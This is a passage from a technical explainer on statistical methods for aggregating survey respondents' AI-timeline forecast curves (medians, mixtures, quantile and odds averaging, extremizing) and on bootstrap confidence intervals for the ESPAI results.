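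With an even number of curves, the usual median is the average of the two middle values, and the equivalence no longer holds. For A and C alone, averaging the probabilities gives a 50% year of 26, while averaging the 50% years gives 55. In a sample of hundreds, the two middle values are normally so close that this doesn't matter.

The median's main strength is that outliers can't move it. C could change her forecast to "never" without affecting the result, so it doesn't matter what number analysts use to code "never". But the median would also still be B's curve if A became certain that the milestone would arrive next year. If 51% of a group gave a milestone no chance by 2080 and the other 49% were certain of it, the median would be 0%, and it would jump to 100% if a few people changed sides. The FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 are close to this case, with one cluster near 0% and another near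 100%.

Medians of the probabilities for separate periods also don't always add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide their probability between an early, a middle and a late period as 60/30/10, 10/30/60 and 20/60/20. The medians are 20%, 30% and 20%, which add up to only 70%. LEAP normally publishes medians, but for this reason Murphy and colleagues switch to averages when a question asks experts to divide 100% between scenarios.

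Trimming is a compromise between the median and the mixture. At each date, the analyst drops the highest and lowest probabilities and averages the rest. The median is the extreme case in which only the middle value remains, as Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) explain in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, a study of how to combine epidemic predictions. If the analyst trimmed 10% at each end of the HLMI answers, a sizeable minority of optimists could still raise the early part of the curve, but a handful could not. A newer variant keeps only the most central forecast, whole. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* attributes this variant to 2026 work by Taylor and shows that it makes sense for someone who believes strongly enough that central forecasts are better. For A, B and C, this variant would again select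 B.

### Averaging years instead of probabilities

Quantile averaging, also known as Vincent averaging, is the horizontal counterpart of the mixture. For each probability $p$, it averages the years at which the individual curves reach $p$:

$$F_Q^{-1}(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i^{-1}(p)$$

For Gamma curves with the same $k$, the year at which each curve reaches a given probability is proportional to $\theta$, so averaging those years gives a Gamma curve with that $k$ and the average $\theta$. For A, B and C, the average $\theta$ is $(6+18+60)/3=28$, and the combined curve reaches 10%, 50% and 90% at 14.9, 47.0 and 108.9 years.

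The quantile average always has the same mean as the mixture, here 56 years, and is never wider. Its standard deviation is 40 years, compared with 69 for the mixture, because disagreement between respondents cancels out in the quantile average but adds to the spread of the mixture.

The rule also preserves the shape of the forecasts it combines, which is its main advantage. Averaging normal distributions this way gives another normal distribution, with the average mean and the average standard deviation. The drawback is that the combined forecast can peak at a value that both forecasters consider unlikely. *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates this with two normal forecasts, one with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25, the other with mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. With equal weights, the quantile average peaks at 2, which is four standard deviations above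 the first forecast's mean and two below the second's.

A more serious problem for surveys of AI timelines is that respondents can give arbitrarily late dates. If C's curve were ten times as long, the mixture would reach 50% at year 32 instead of year 28, but the quantile average would reach it at year 349 instead of year 47.

The actual answers are even more extreme. In Adamczewski's table of the 2023 data, the median answer for a 10% chance of FAOL is 40 years, but the mean is 508,000 years because of a few "never" answers.

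Dropping the "never" answers wouldn't fully solve the problem. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) examines a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and finds that the errors of point forecasts seem to have very fat tails. Its simulations show that averages of samples from such distributions may never converge, however large the sample. Averages of probabilities can't behave this way, because no respondent can give more than 100%.

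The result also depends on the scale used for averaging. People who forecast distant events are plausibly as likely to give double the true number of years as half of it, which is a reason to average the logarithms of the years. For A, B and C, this means taking the geometric mean of 6, 18 and 60, which is 18.6. The 50% year is then 31 instead of 47. The mixture and the median are the same on either scale, so neither requires choosing one.

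### The geometric mean of odds

Another vertical method converts each probability into odds, takes the geometric mean and converts the result back:

$$\frac{\tilde F(t)}{1-\tilde F(t)}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)}\right)^{1/n}$$

At year 30, A, B and C give probabilities of 96.0%, 49.6% and 9.0%, or odds of 23.7, 0.985 and 0.099. The product of the odds is 2.32, and its cube root, 1.32, is their geometric mean. This converts to a combined probability of $1.32/(1+1.32)=57.0\%$, compared with 51.5% from the mixture.

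The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive than the arithmetic mean to differences between very small probabilities. In Adamczewski's example, the two forecasters in one group give 1% and 10%, and those in another give 0.1% and 10%. The arithmetic means are almost the same, at 5.5% and 5.05%, but the geometric means of the odds correspond to 3.2% and 1.0%. This larger difference is appropriate if the forecaster who gave 0.1% has a good reason for it, but the arithmetic mean is safer if that forecaster is merely overconfident.

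Unlike the mixture, the method also handles new evidence consistently. If a discovery triples everyone's odds that a milestone will arrive by 2050, the combined odds triple too.

However, the method fails on ESPAI data. If one respondent gives a probability of exactly 0%, the combined probability is 0%, whatever the other respondents think. One answer of exactly 100% makes it 100%, and if both occur the result is undefined. Many respondents do answer 0% or 100%, and many fitted curves come so close to one of these values that a computer rounds them to it. Adamczewski points out that this rounding is asymmetric. Computers can store a probability of $10^{-18}$ but round $1-10^{-18}$ to 1, so one near-certain forecast that a milestone will arrive can force the combined probability to 100%, while an equally confident forecast that it won't arrive can't force it to 0%.

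The usual remedy is to winsorize the data, which means replacing extreme values with less extreme ones, for example raising every probability below 1% to 1% and lowering every probability above 99% to 99%. Adamczewski rejects this method for a headline figure because the choice of limits has a very large effect on the result. He found informally that limits of about 10% and 90% give roughly the same curve as the ordinary mean. These limits seem too strict, as he notes, because half of the respondents were explicitly asked about probabilities of 10% and 90%.

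The geometric mean has problems even without exact zeros. By year 100, A's curve gives odds of about a million to one in favor of the milestone having arrived, which pulls the geometric mean up to 99.7% even though C's curve gives roughly even odds. A's last answer was 90% by year 23, so the million-to-one odds come from the thin tail of the Gamma formula rather than from A. The result can therefore depend heavily on the curve family, which hardly affects the mixture. A lognormal curve with the same 50% and 90% years would put A's odds at about 5,000 to one and lower the combined odds from 334 to one to 58 to one, but it would change the mixture by less than 0.01 percentage points.

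The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the densities instead of the odds. For A, B and C, this gives a Gamma curve with $k=2$ and $\theta=12.6$, the harmonic mean of their scales. Its 50% year is 21, compared with 27 for the geometric mean of odds. The two methods agree for a single yes-or-no question but not for a whole timeline, so a report that uses "geometric pooling" needs to specify which method was used.

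### Gamma fits and the Samotsvety forecasts

The geometric mean of odds works better for small groups of forecasters who avoid 0% and 100%. One example comes from the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose members gave both probabilities for fixed years and years for fixed probabilities of AGI. For a review of AI timelines by Epoch AI, a research institute, an analyst fitted a Gamma curve to each member's forecast, as AI Impacts does, but then combined the curves with the geometric mean of odds. Samotsvety (2023) had already combined the stated numbers directly in several ways:

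| Method | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | 90% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the stated answers | 31% | 63% | 81% | 2164 |
| Geometric mean of the stated odds | 30% | 63% | 82% | |
| Gamma fits, then geometric mean of odds | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2104 |

The first two rows are almost identical because members of the group mostly agreed. The third row differs more, with a probability of 89% by 2100 and a 90% year six decades earlier. Applying the geometric mean directly to the stated probabilities for 2100 gives only 82%, so most of the difference must come from the Gamma fits, whose thin tails give too little probability to late arrival.

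In its table, Epoch AI combines judgement-based forecasts, such as Samotsvety's and the 2022 ESPAI result, using a weighted geometric mean of odds, and gets a 50% year of 2045. It combines forecasts from quantitative models using a weighted arithmetic mean of probabilities, and gets 2089. Part of the 44-year gap could come from the different rules, so the gap doesn't reliably measure how far judgement and models differ.

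### Extremizing

The previous section described two experts with independent evidence who both give 80%, when the correct probability is 94%. None of the rules so far would produce 94%, because each of them returns 80% when everybody says 80%. Extremizing pushes the combined forecast further from 50%. In the version based on odds, one raises the geometric mean of the odds to a power $a$ greater than 1:

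$$\frac{\hat F(t)}{1-\hat F(t)}=\left[\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)}\right)^{1/n}\right]^{a}$$

Each expert's 80% corresponds to odds of 4, and 94% to odds of about 16, so the correct power is $a=2$. If both experts had relied on the same piece of evidence, the correct combined forecast would have been 80%, and $a$ should have been 1. The power measures how much independent information the forecasters have between them. The logit model that Satopää and colleagues proposed in 2014 averages the logarithms of the odds and multiplies the result by $a$, which analysts estimate from forecasts with known outcomes.

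Ranjan and Gneiting took a different route in 2010. They started from the result that an average of calibrated, differing forecasts isn't itself calibrated, and corrected the average by passing it through the CDF $H_{\alpha,\beta}$ of a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1:

$$\hat F(t)=H_{\alpha,\beta}\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iF_i(t)\right)$$

With $\alpha=\beta=1$ this changes nothing. With $\alpha=\beta=3$ it turns 80% into 94.2%, leaves 50% unchanged and turns 20% into 5.8%, which is almost exactly the correction the two experts need. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) reports that Ranjan and Gneiting chose the parameters and weights that best fitted past data, and that the corrected pool was both better calibrated and sharper than the plain one.

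Both corrections are hard to justify for AI timelines. HLMI has never arrived, so nobody can estimate $a$, $\alpha$ or $\beta$ from past cases, and estimates from other questions may not apply. AI researchers also read many of the same papers, so 1,714 respondents have far fewer than 1,714 independent pieces of evidence.

Extremizing is especially hard to defend when forecasters disagree. For A, B and C, $a=2$ gives an 80% chance that the milestone will arrive between years 17 and 39. A's 50% year of 10 and C's of 101 both fall outside that range. Despite this tenfold difference, the combined forecast is more precise in relative terms than any of the three individual forecasts.

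### Medians of the Gamma parameters

For their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues combined the parameters of the fitted curves instead of their heights or years. They took the median of all the shapes $k_i$ and, separately, the median of all the scales $\theta_i$, and used the Gamma curve with those two values as the group forecast:

$$F_{\text{par}}(t)=F\bigl(t;\ \operatorname{median}(k_i),\ \operatorname{median}(\theta_i)\bigr)$$

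They had planned to use the mixture, as the 2016 survey did, and kept it as a robustness check. They switched to median parameters because work by Tidwell and colleagues suggested that these produce more accurate forecasts, the calculation is simpler, and outliers have less influence. They also expected median parameters to compress the forecasts towards the middle less than averaging does, citing a 2014 paper by Baron and colleagues on reasons to make combined forecasts more extreme.

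Zhang and colleagues report that the two methods gave very similar 50% years for the 2019 answers. When they reanalysed the 2016 answers with median parameters, the 50% year was 2058, three years earlier than the published 2061. The median-parameter curve was steeper overall than the mixture. Since both methods used Gamma fits, this difference must come mainly from how they treat disagreement between respondents, which widens the mixture but not the median-parameter curve.

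The method has a less obvious weakness. A respondent's $k$ and $\theta$ belong together, and the two medians can come from different people. The result also changes if one describes the same curves with different parameters. Consider three new respondents, X, Y and Z:

| | k | θ | Mean (k × θ) | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 30 | 30 | 21 |
| Y | 10 | 2 | 20 | 19 |
| Z | 3 | 20 | 60 | 53 |
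| Medians of k and θ | 3 | 20 | 60 | 53 |
| Medians of k and the mean | 3 | 10 | 30 | 27 |

The median of the shapes is 3 and the median of the scales is 20, so the group forecast has a mean of 60 years. This is Z's forecast, the latest of the three. But a Gamma curve's shape and mean describe it just as well as its shape and scale. The median of the three means is 30 years, so using the medians of shape and mean gives a group forecast with a mean of 30 years, half the first result, from the same fitted curves.

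The pointwise median avoids this because it depends only on the curves. Its 50% year is 21 for this group. Median parameters also resist outliers, but they lack this advantage and can produce a forecast later than most respondents' forecasts at every probability. The methods agreed in the 2019 survey, so real samples don't have to behave this badly, but an analyst can only check a given sample by computing the pointwise median as well.

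### Which requirements a rule can meet

Statisticians have long tried to choose a rule by listing axioms that a good one should meet, work that Genest and Zidek reviewed in 1986. But no rule can meet both requirements from the previous section, consistency across the timeline and consistency under updating, so the axioms alone don't determine which rule to use.

Scoring rules provide another way to compare the options. A scoring rule measures how bad a forecast was once the outcome is known. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for arrival and 0 for no arrival. Each scoring rule defines a distance between forecasts, and Neyman and Roughgarden named the combined forecast with the smallest average distance from the individual ones the quasi-arithmetic pool. For the Brier score, this pool is the ordinary average. For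 the logarithmic score, which has no upper limit on the penalty for confident mistakes, it is the logarithmic pool, although measuring the distance in the opposite direction gives the ordinary average.

*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* extends the result for the Brier score to a large family of scoring rules. It includes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares an entire forecast curve with the outcome. For this family the mixture also has a guaranteed benefit:

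$$\text{score of the mixture}=\text{average score of the members}-\text{disagreement}$$

Lower scores are better, so the mixture always does at least as well as its members on average. For A, B and C at year 30, the disagreement is 0.126. If the milestone has arrived by then, their Brier scores average 0.361 and the mixture scores 0.235. If it hasn't, they average 0.392 and the mixture scores 0.266. In both cases the improvement equals the disagreement. The mixture can score worse than the best respondent, but nobody knows in advance who that is.

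The same paper finds that when every member's stated uncertainty matches the size of their errors, the quantile average is normally more confident than the mixture without becoming overconfident. But it isn't fully calibrated either, even if all the individual forecasts are.

### Tests in other fields

Nobody can test these rules on the arrival of HLMI, so the evidence comes from forecasts of other things. In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (2013), Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler compared the two averages using economists' forecasts of GDP growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and found that quantile averaging did better. *Forecast combinations* reports that they attributed this partly to the mixture's underconfidence, and that a 2017 paper by Busetti also favoured quantile averaging over the linear and logarithmic pools when the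 individual forecasts had large biases.

Roger Cooke, who studies expert judgement, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Cooke (2023), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, used 49 studies in which experts had given probability distributions for quantities that could later be checked. For each study, he tested whether the outcomes were compatible with the combined forecast:

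| Combination | Rejected at the 5% level | Rejected at the 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile averaging | 28 of 49 | 15 of 49 |
| Mixture, equal weights | 2 of 49 | 1 of 49 |
| Mixture, weights based on performance | 3 of 49 | 1 of 49 |

The mixtures failed a calibration test at the 5% level in about two or three of 49 studies, as often as a perfectly calibrated forecast would by chance. The quantile averages were the most precise forecasts but failed more than half the time.

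Cooke traces the excess precision to the densities. The slope of a quantile curve is one divided by the density, so averaging the curves averages these reciprocals. The density of the result is the harmonic mean of the individual densities, each taken at that expert's own $p$-quantile. The result can have a high density at values where few experts placed any.

These results are compatible with the theory that the quantile average doesn't become overconfident if the experts' own uncertainty is realistic. If the experts are individually overconfident, the average is too, because it doesn't widen to reflect their disagreement. Cooke's figures therefore suggest that overconfidence is common among experts in many fields. Economists who forecast growth and inflation get regular feedback, which could explain why a sharper average suited their forecasts. AI researchers get no such feedback on their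 HLMI forecasts, and their polarised answers about FAOL look more like the overconfidence in Cooke's studies.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compares two ways to get a single number from a group of experts. One combines their medians directly, and the other combines their distributions and then takes the median of the result. On data from 530 experts and 580 questions with known answers, the second method was 46% better than the equally weighted combination of medians when it used equal weights, and 65% better when it used weights based on performance. For A, B and C, the average of the medians is 47 years and the median of the mixture is 28. The study supports the ESPAI practice of building the full curve before reading off a 50% year, although it doesn't test the median of medians, which outliers affect much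 less.

Howerton and colleagues tested which average suits which kind of disagreement between models. They simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000 people over 52 weeks, which let them control why the models disagreed. The four models had different transmission rates. In one set-up, immunity also lasted in two of the models and waned after 26 weeks on average in the other two. The team ran each model 100,000 times to produce its forecast and combined the four forecasts in both ways. They then used the CRPS to score the results against 1,000 simulated outcomes for each of ten possible truths.

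Waning immunity strongly affects the total number of cases, because it allows the disease to keep circulating. When the models disagreed about whether immunity wanes, the mixture scored better than the quantile average for 84% of the outcomes. The mixture had peaks near the totals that the two kinds of models predicted, whereas the quantile average had a peak between them, where few outcomes fell. Waning hardly affects the number of cases in the worst week, which comes before immunity has time to fade. The models' predictions for that week differed mainly because of their transmission rates, and the quantile average scored better than the mixture for 54% of the outcomes. This rose to 71% when the true rate was the average of the four assumed rates.

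They also added a fifth model with an unusually high transmission rate. Dropping the highest and lowest probabilities at each value improved the mixture's score for the worst week 69% of the time. A quantile average, trimmed or not, was still best for 59% of the worst-week outcomes, but a mixture was best for 70% of the outcomes for the total number of cases.

The percentages depend on which truths the team chose to simulate, all of which came from models like the ones being combined, so they don't show how often either rule would win on real epidemics. They are useful because they link the choice of rule to the source of the disagreement. If forecasters hold different theories and one is probably right, averaging away their differences leaves a forecast that fits none of the theories. The differences should cancel out if forecasters share a theory and differ only by random error.

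Surveys of AI researchers probably contain both kinds of disagreement. Someone who expects current methods to lead directly to HLMI has a different theory from someone who thinks it requires several unknown breakthroughs. But part of the spread comes from how the questions are worded. The HLMI curves for the two framings reach 50% after 17 and 34 years. That gap doesn't reflect rival theories about AI, so there is a case for averaging the years between framings while mixing the respondents' curves within each. This would barely change the headline result, since the average of 17 and 34 is 25.5 years and the mixture gave 24.

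*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) treats the mixture as vertical averaging and the quantile average as horizontal averaging, and proposes averaging at an angle in between. The result has the same mean as the other two averages. The paper suggests using data to find which direction works best in each application. There are no such data for HLMI, so the angle would be another arbitrary setting.

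### Two summaries from the same panel

LEAP uses different rules for different purposes. For most quantities, its experts give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the headline number is the median of their 50th percentiles. This number describes a central expert and does not measure the experts' uncertainty.

To show the uncertainty as well, Murphy and colleagues build "pooled distributions". They fit a curve to each person's three percentiles, using a Beta distribution if the quantity has both a lower and an upper limit and a Gamma distribution if it has only one. Their fit minimises squared errors in the quantity, whereas ESPAI's fit minimises them in the probabilities. They then combine the curves into a mixture using the panel's survey weights, and draw random samples from it to find its percentiles.

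Murphy and colleagues also split the variance of these mixtures in the way described earlier. Across all questions that allowed experts to express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from the experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. The typical expert's range alone therefore leaves out about half of the total variation. These figures need some caution because the experts gave no information about values below their 25th percentile or above their 75th, and Murphy and colleagues warn that the extrapolated tails may be less reliable.

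The paper describes a pooled distribution as the outcomes predicted by "the average expert", but like any mixture, it is better pictured as the prediction of a randomly chosen expert.

### Describing opinion and predicting the event

A review by McAndrew and colleagues separates two aims that people often confuse when discussing these rules. One is to represent the experts' collective uncertainty in a distribution. The other is to predict accurately, which can be judged only by comparing forecasts with outcomes.

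The pointwise median is the best choice for describing what a typical researcher thinks. It doesn't depend on extreme answers, the time scale or the parameters of the fitted curves, and it is easy to understand as the probability that half of the respondents exceeded. It should come with a measure of disagreement, such as the range that contains the middle half of the curves, because the median alone doesn't show whether the group is divided. The mixture suits a reader who wants to count every respondent's probability equally, including minority views.

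There is no direct evidence for any rule for combining forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. The mixture still seems the most reasonable default. It needs no parameters estimated from past arrivals, it can't do worse than the average respondent on common scores, and it performed well in Cooke's studies, where experts were often overconfident. Someone who trusts the individual forecasts more could trim the mixture or use the median. Quantile averaging works poorly when a few people answer "never", and the geometric mean of odds works poorly when many people answer 0% or 100%.

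The consequences of a mistake also matter when choosing a rule. Howerton and colleagues warn that a mixture can overstate the chance of extreme outcomes and prompt needlessly drastic action, while a quantile average can understate it and leave decision makers unprepared. For A, B and C, the chance of arrival within ten years is 20.5% under the mixture and 5.0% under quantile averaging. A government deciding whether to prepare for early arrival could act differently depending on which number it used, so it should see both before choosing a rule.

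## Bootstrap confidence intervals

Whichever rule analysts choose, the resulting curve has sampling error. ESPAI's analysts estimate this error with the bootstrap, a method Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, because they can't repeat the survey many times to see how much the curve moves. The bootstrap treats the respondents as a small copy of the population and draws new samples from them.

### The algorithm

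The analyst first fits a curve $F_i(t)$ to each of the $n$ respondents' answers, and then:

1. draws $n$ respondents at random with replacement, so that some people come up several times and others not at all;
2. averages the curves of the people drawn, which gives one resampled aggregate $\bar F^*(t)$;
3. repeats steps 1 and 2 several thousand times;
4. sorts the resampled heights at each year and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval for that year.

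Joining the ends of the intervals across the years gives the shaded band in the published charts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* used 10,000 draws. Zhang and colleagues used the same number, but in step 2 they took the medians of the drawn people's Gamma parameters, which was their rule for combining forecasts. The bootstrap works with almost any such rule, as long as the analyst applies the same one to every draw.

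Drawing three times with replacement from respondents A, B and C gives 27 equally likely outcomes. At year 30 their curves give probabilities of 96.0%, 49.6% and 9.0%, so drawing A twice and C once gives an average of 67%, while drawing B once and C twice gives 23%. The lowest possible average, 9.0%, comes from drawing C three times, which has a 1 in 27 (3.7%) chance. Since that is more than 2.5%, the 95% interval starts at 9.0%, and for the same reason it ends at 96.0%. This interval is too wide to be useful, which is appropriate with only three respondents.

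More draws reduce the randomness of the simulation but don't make the band narrower. With 10,000 draws, a second run would typically move each edge of the band by one or two percent of its distance from the curve.

### Checking the width by hand

For the ordinary average at a single year, the simulation isn't strictly necessary. It gives almost the same answer as the textbook formula for the error of a mean:

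$$\text{half-width}\approx1.96\,\frac{s(t)}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $s(t)$ is the standard deviation of the respondents' probabilities for year $t$. Suppose that $s$ is 0.35 for HLMI in 2047, when the published curve is at 50%. This would mean that disagreement makes up about half of the total variance at that date, which is plausible given the estimate of roughly 40% for year 20 in the fixed-years half. With 1,714 respondents, the half-width is

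$$1.96\times\frac{0.35}{\sqrt{1714}}=0.017$$

or 1.7 percentage points. The assumed 0.35 can't be far enough off to change the picture. The largest possible standard deviation for probabilities is 0.5, when half of the group says 0% and the other half says 100%, and even that would give only 2.4 points.

Dividing an error in percentage points by the slope of the curve gives the error in years. The HLMI curve rises by about two points a year on average between 2027 and 2047, but it is flattening by 2047, so its slope there is probably between one and two points a year. An error of 1.7 points therefore corresponds to roughly one to two years, and the interval around 2047 runs from about 2045 to 2049 at the widest.

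Repeating the calculation for each survey round shows how much of the interval's width depends on the number of respondents. The table uses assumed standard deviations of 0.35 for HLMI and 0.40 for FAOL, where opinions are more polarised. The answer counts come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2016 counts include answers later removed during data cleaning.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
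| HLMI answers | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Half-width for HLMI (points) | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| FAOL answers | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| Half-width for FAOL (points) | 8.0 | 5.5 | 2.8 |

The calculation assumes the same amount of disagreement in both rounds, so both bands are about half as wide in 2023 as in 2022 only because the number of answers nearly quadrupled. With the 2022 sample size, the standard deviation for HLMI would have had to fall from 0.35 to about 0.18 to narrow its band as much.

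The respondents' own uncertainty doesn't appear in the formula, so if all 1,714 people had given the same vague curve, the band would have no width.

For FAOL, a small error in probability means a large error in years. The curve rises by only about half a percentage point a year before it reaches 50%, so an error of 2.8 points corresponds to almost six years. The interval extends further on the late side because the curve is much flatter after 50%. Individual tasks have even fewer answers. Some had as few as 24 in 2016, which gives a half-width of about 14 points.

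### An interval for the 50% year

The table by Grace and colleagues lists the 50% years without intervals, but readers can find them on the chart. A horizontal line at 50% crosses the upper edge of the band at the early end of the interval and the lower edge at the late end.

An analyst with the data would more naturally find the year in which each resampled curve reaches 50% and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these years. The two methods give the same result because the curves never fall. A resampled curve reaches 50% by year $t$ exactly when its height at year $t$ is at least 50%. So the year by which 2.5% of the resampled curves have reached 50% is also the year in which the upper edge of the band, the 97.5th percentile of the heights, reaches 50%.

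This works for any other height too, such as 10%. The interval for the year is shorter where the curve is steep and longer where it is flat, even if the band has the same vertical width in both places.

### One year at a time, or the whole curve

Analysts compute the band one year at a time, so the 95% applies to each year separately. If a reader picks one year in advance, its interval has about a 95% chance of containing the value that the whole population would have given. The band is less likely to contain the population's curve at *every* year, because it could miss at any of them.

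The chance that 95% intervals at ten different dates are all right is somewhere between 60% and 95%. It would be $0.95^{10}\approx 60\%$ if the errors were independent, but errors at neighbouring dates usually occur together, because a resample with many optimists gives high probabilities for both 2040 and 2045.

An extreme case shows how much wider a band for the whole curve might have to be. Suppose every respondent is certain of one date, so that the aggregate at year $t$ is the share of people whose date has passed. A classical result by Kolmogorov then implies that a band needs a half-width of about $1.36/\sqrt n$ to contain the entire curve 95% of the time, compared with $0.98/\sqrt n$ for a single year near the middle. With 1,714 respondents, that is 3.3 percentage points instead of 2.4. Real respondents give smooth curves, which make the errors at different dates more closely correlated,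 so the band probably needs less widening than this.

The bootstrap can produce such a band from the same draws. For each resampled curve, the analyst divides the gap between it and the original aggregate in each year by that year's standard error, and records the largest result. The 95th percentile of these largest values then replaces 1.96 in the formula for the half-width.

The distinction matters to someone who looks along two curves for dates at which they differ, or who compares many milestones, but hardly to someone who wants only the 50% year. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, four named occupations, HLMI and FAOL. If each of these 45 milestones has a separate 95% interval, we should expect about two of the intervals to miss the population's value by chance.

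### Why analysts draw people, not answers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* clustered its bootstrap on respondents, according to its caption and methods section. A cluster is a group of observations that tend to resemble each other, here all the answers from one person. Someone who is more optimistic than average about year 10 is usually more optimistic about years 20 and 40 too, so her three answers contain less information than one answer from each of three people.

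Suppose each person gives $m$ answers, and the correlation between two answers from the same person is $\rho$, after subtracting the group's average for each date. The variance of the overall average is then larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With $m=3$ and a correlation of $\rho=0.6$, the design effect is 2.2. An analyst who treats the points as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of $\sqrt{2.2}$, or about 1.5. The 1,714 respondents gave 5,142 points on their HLMI curves, but for estimating an average these would be equivalent to only about 2,340 independent points. At $\rho=1$, the second and third answers would add no information, and the design effect would be 3.

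Resampling whole people solves the problem without requiring a value for $\rho$. Each resample includes either all of a person's answers or none of them, which preserves the correlation between them. Field and Welsh (2007), in *Bootstrapping Clustered Data*, found that this approach estimates the variance correctly in large samples under both models they studied.

For the averaged Gamma curves, the precaution is built in, because the three points have already become one curve and nobody could draw them separately. It makes a difference for methods that use the raw points, such as LOESS. Zhang and colleagues faced the problem when they compared the 2016 and 2019 answers of the people they had surveyed again. The 22 people in the fixed-years framing gave 66 pairs of old and new probabilities. A signed-rank test designed for clustered data gave a test statistic of 2.23 and a p-value of 0.026,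 which suggests that this half of the panel had moved towards later dates. If the correlation was 0.6, a test that ignored the clustering would have given a statistic of roughly 3.3 and a p-value near 0.001. (For the 27 people in the other framing, the p-value was 0.86.)

Small panels need extra caution even with clustering. *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2008) cautions that standard tests produce too many significant results when there are only about five to thirty clusters, and both halves of this panel fall within that range.

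Clustering also matters when analysts average over several milestones, because each respondent in 2022 and 2023 answered questions about four tasks. Grace and colleagues report that the 50% years of 32 tasks moved 1.0 years earlier on average between those rounds, with a standard deviation of 2.0 and a standard error of 0.18. The usual formula gives a standard error of $2.0/\sqrt{32}=0.35$, about twice as large, and it isn't clear how they got the smaller number. Even 0.35 treats the 32 shifts as independent, although a single optimist can affect four of them. A cluster bootstrap would resample whole respondents within each round, recalculate all 32 shifts each time, and average them. The average shift would probably still be distinguishable from zero, but by a much smaller margin than the published standard error implies.

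Respondents may also be clustered, because invitations go to every author of a paper, and colleagues in one laboratory may share views and prompt each other to answer. If respondents came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the design effect would be 1.4 and the band should be about 18% wider.

### Drawing within each framing

An ordinary bootstrap draws respondents from both framings together, so the balance between the framings varies between resamples. One resample might contain 900 people who were given probabilities and 812 who were given years, instead of the actual 875 and 837. Since the first group expects HLMI much earlier, this variation widens the band. But it isn't a real source of error, because the survey assigned the framings in equal proportions and a repeat of the survey would too.

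The remedy is to draw 875 people from the first group and 837 from the second, average each group's curves, and then take the mean of the two averages. Its standard error at any year is

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{prob}}^2}{n_{\text{prob}}}+\frac{s_{\text{years}}^2}{n_{\text{years}}}}$$

where $s_{\text{prob}}$ and $s_{\text{years}}$ are the standard deviations within the two groups. In 2047 the two curves are at roughly 60% and 40%. A gap of that size accounts for about 8% of the variance between respondents, so drawing within the framings reduces the half-width from 1.66 to 1.59 points. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* mentions clustering but not this refinement, and little depends on it. With or without it, each resample mixes the two questionnaires in nearly the same proportions, so the band hardly reflects the gap between them.

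### What the band leaves out

Errors that are the same in every resample have no effect on the width of the band, however large they are.

The fitted curves are one source of uncertainty that the bootstrap intervals omit. Analysts fit the curves once and hold them fixed, so the bootstrap treats each Gamma curve as if the respondent had drawn it herself. Refitting them in each resample wouldn't help, because the same three answers would give the same curve. The omitted uncertainty is small for HLMI, but for FAOL it can exceed the sampling error. Respondents who answered 0% for every FAOL period make the aggregate probability at its 50% year uncertain by up to 7.5 percentage points, while the bootstrap interval has a half-width of about 2.8 points.

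Decisions about data cleaning can also shift the result. Grace and colleagues corrected the 2022 result by one year, which is a sizeable fraction of the width of the interval based on sampling error alone.

All resamples also share the question's wording and any bias in who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that selection effects may overweight researchers who are optimistic about their field. The bootstrap resamples only people who answered, so it can't detect this bias.

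The 2022 survey invited a randomly chosen half of the authors at two conferences. The 2023 survey invited everyone whose email address the team could find, and the 15% who took part selected themselves. The confidence band is therefore valid for the field only if those who took part resemble a random draw from it, which nobody can check fully.

Finally, the interval doesn't account for errors that researchers share. If the field overestimates or underestimates how far current methods will go, each resample will reproduce that bias. The 95% refers to the average opinion of AI researchers, not to the chance that HLMI arrives between 2045 and 2049, which the aggregate forecast puts at only a few percent.

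### How Grace and colleagues tested the change between rounds

Judging whether two curves differ by checking whether their confidence bands overlap tends to be too strict. If the bands don't overlap at some year, the difference in that year is significant at the 5% level, but it can also be significant when they overlap slightly. For example, bands with half-widths of 3.2 and 1.7 points overlap until the curves are 4.9 points apart, but a gap of $\sqrt{3.2^2+1.7^2}=3.6$ points is enough for significance.

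Grace and colleagues applied Yuen's test to the 50% years that people in the fixed-probabilities half stated directly, and didn't test the gap between the curves. Yuen's test compares trimmed means, which leave out a fixed share of the lowest and highest answers, typically 20% at each end.

Suppose ten people give 50% years of 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 20, 30, 50, 100 and 1,000. Their mean is 126. Without the two lowest and the two highest answers, it is 24, and it would stay at 24 if the last person had written "never". The test divides the difference between the two trimmed means by its standard error:

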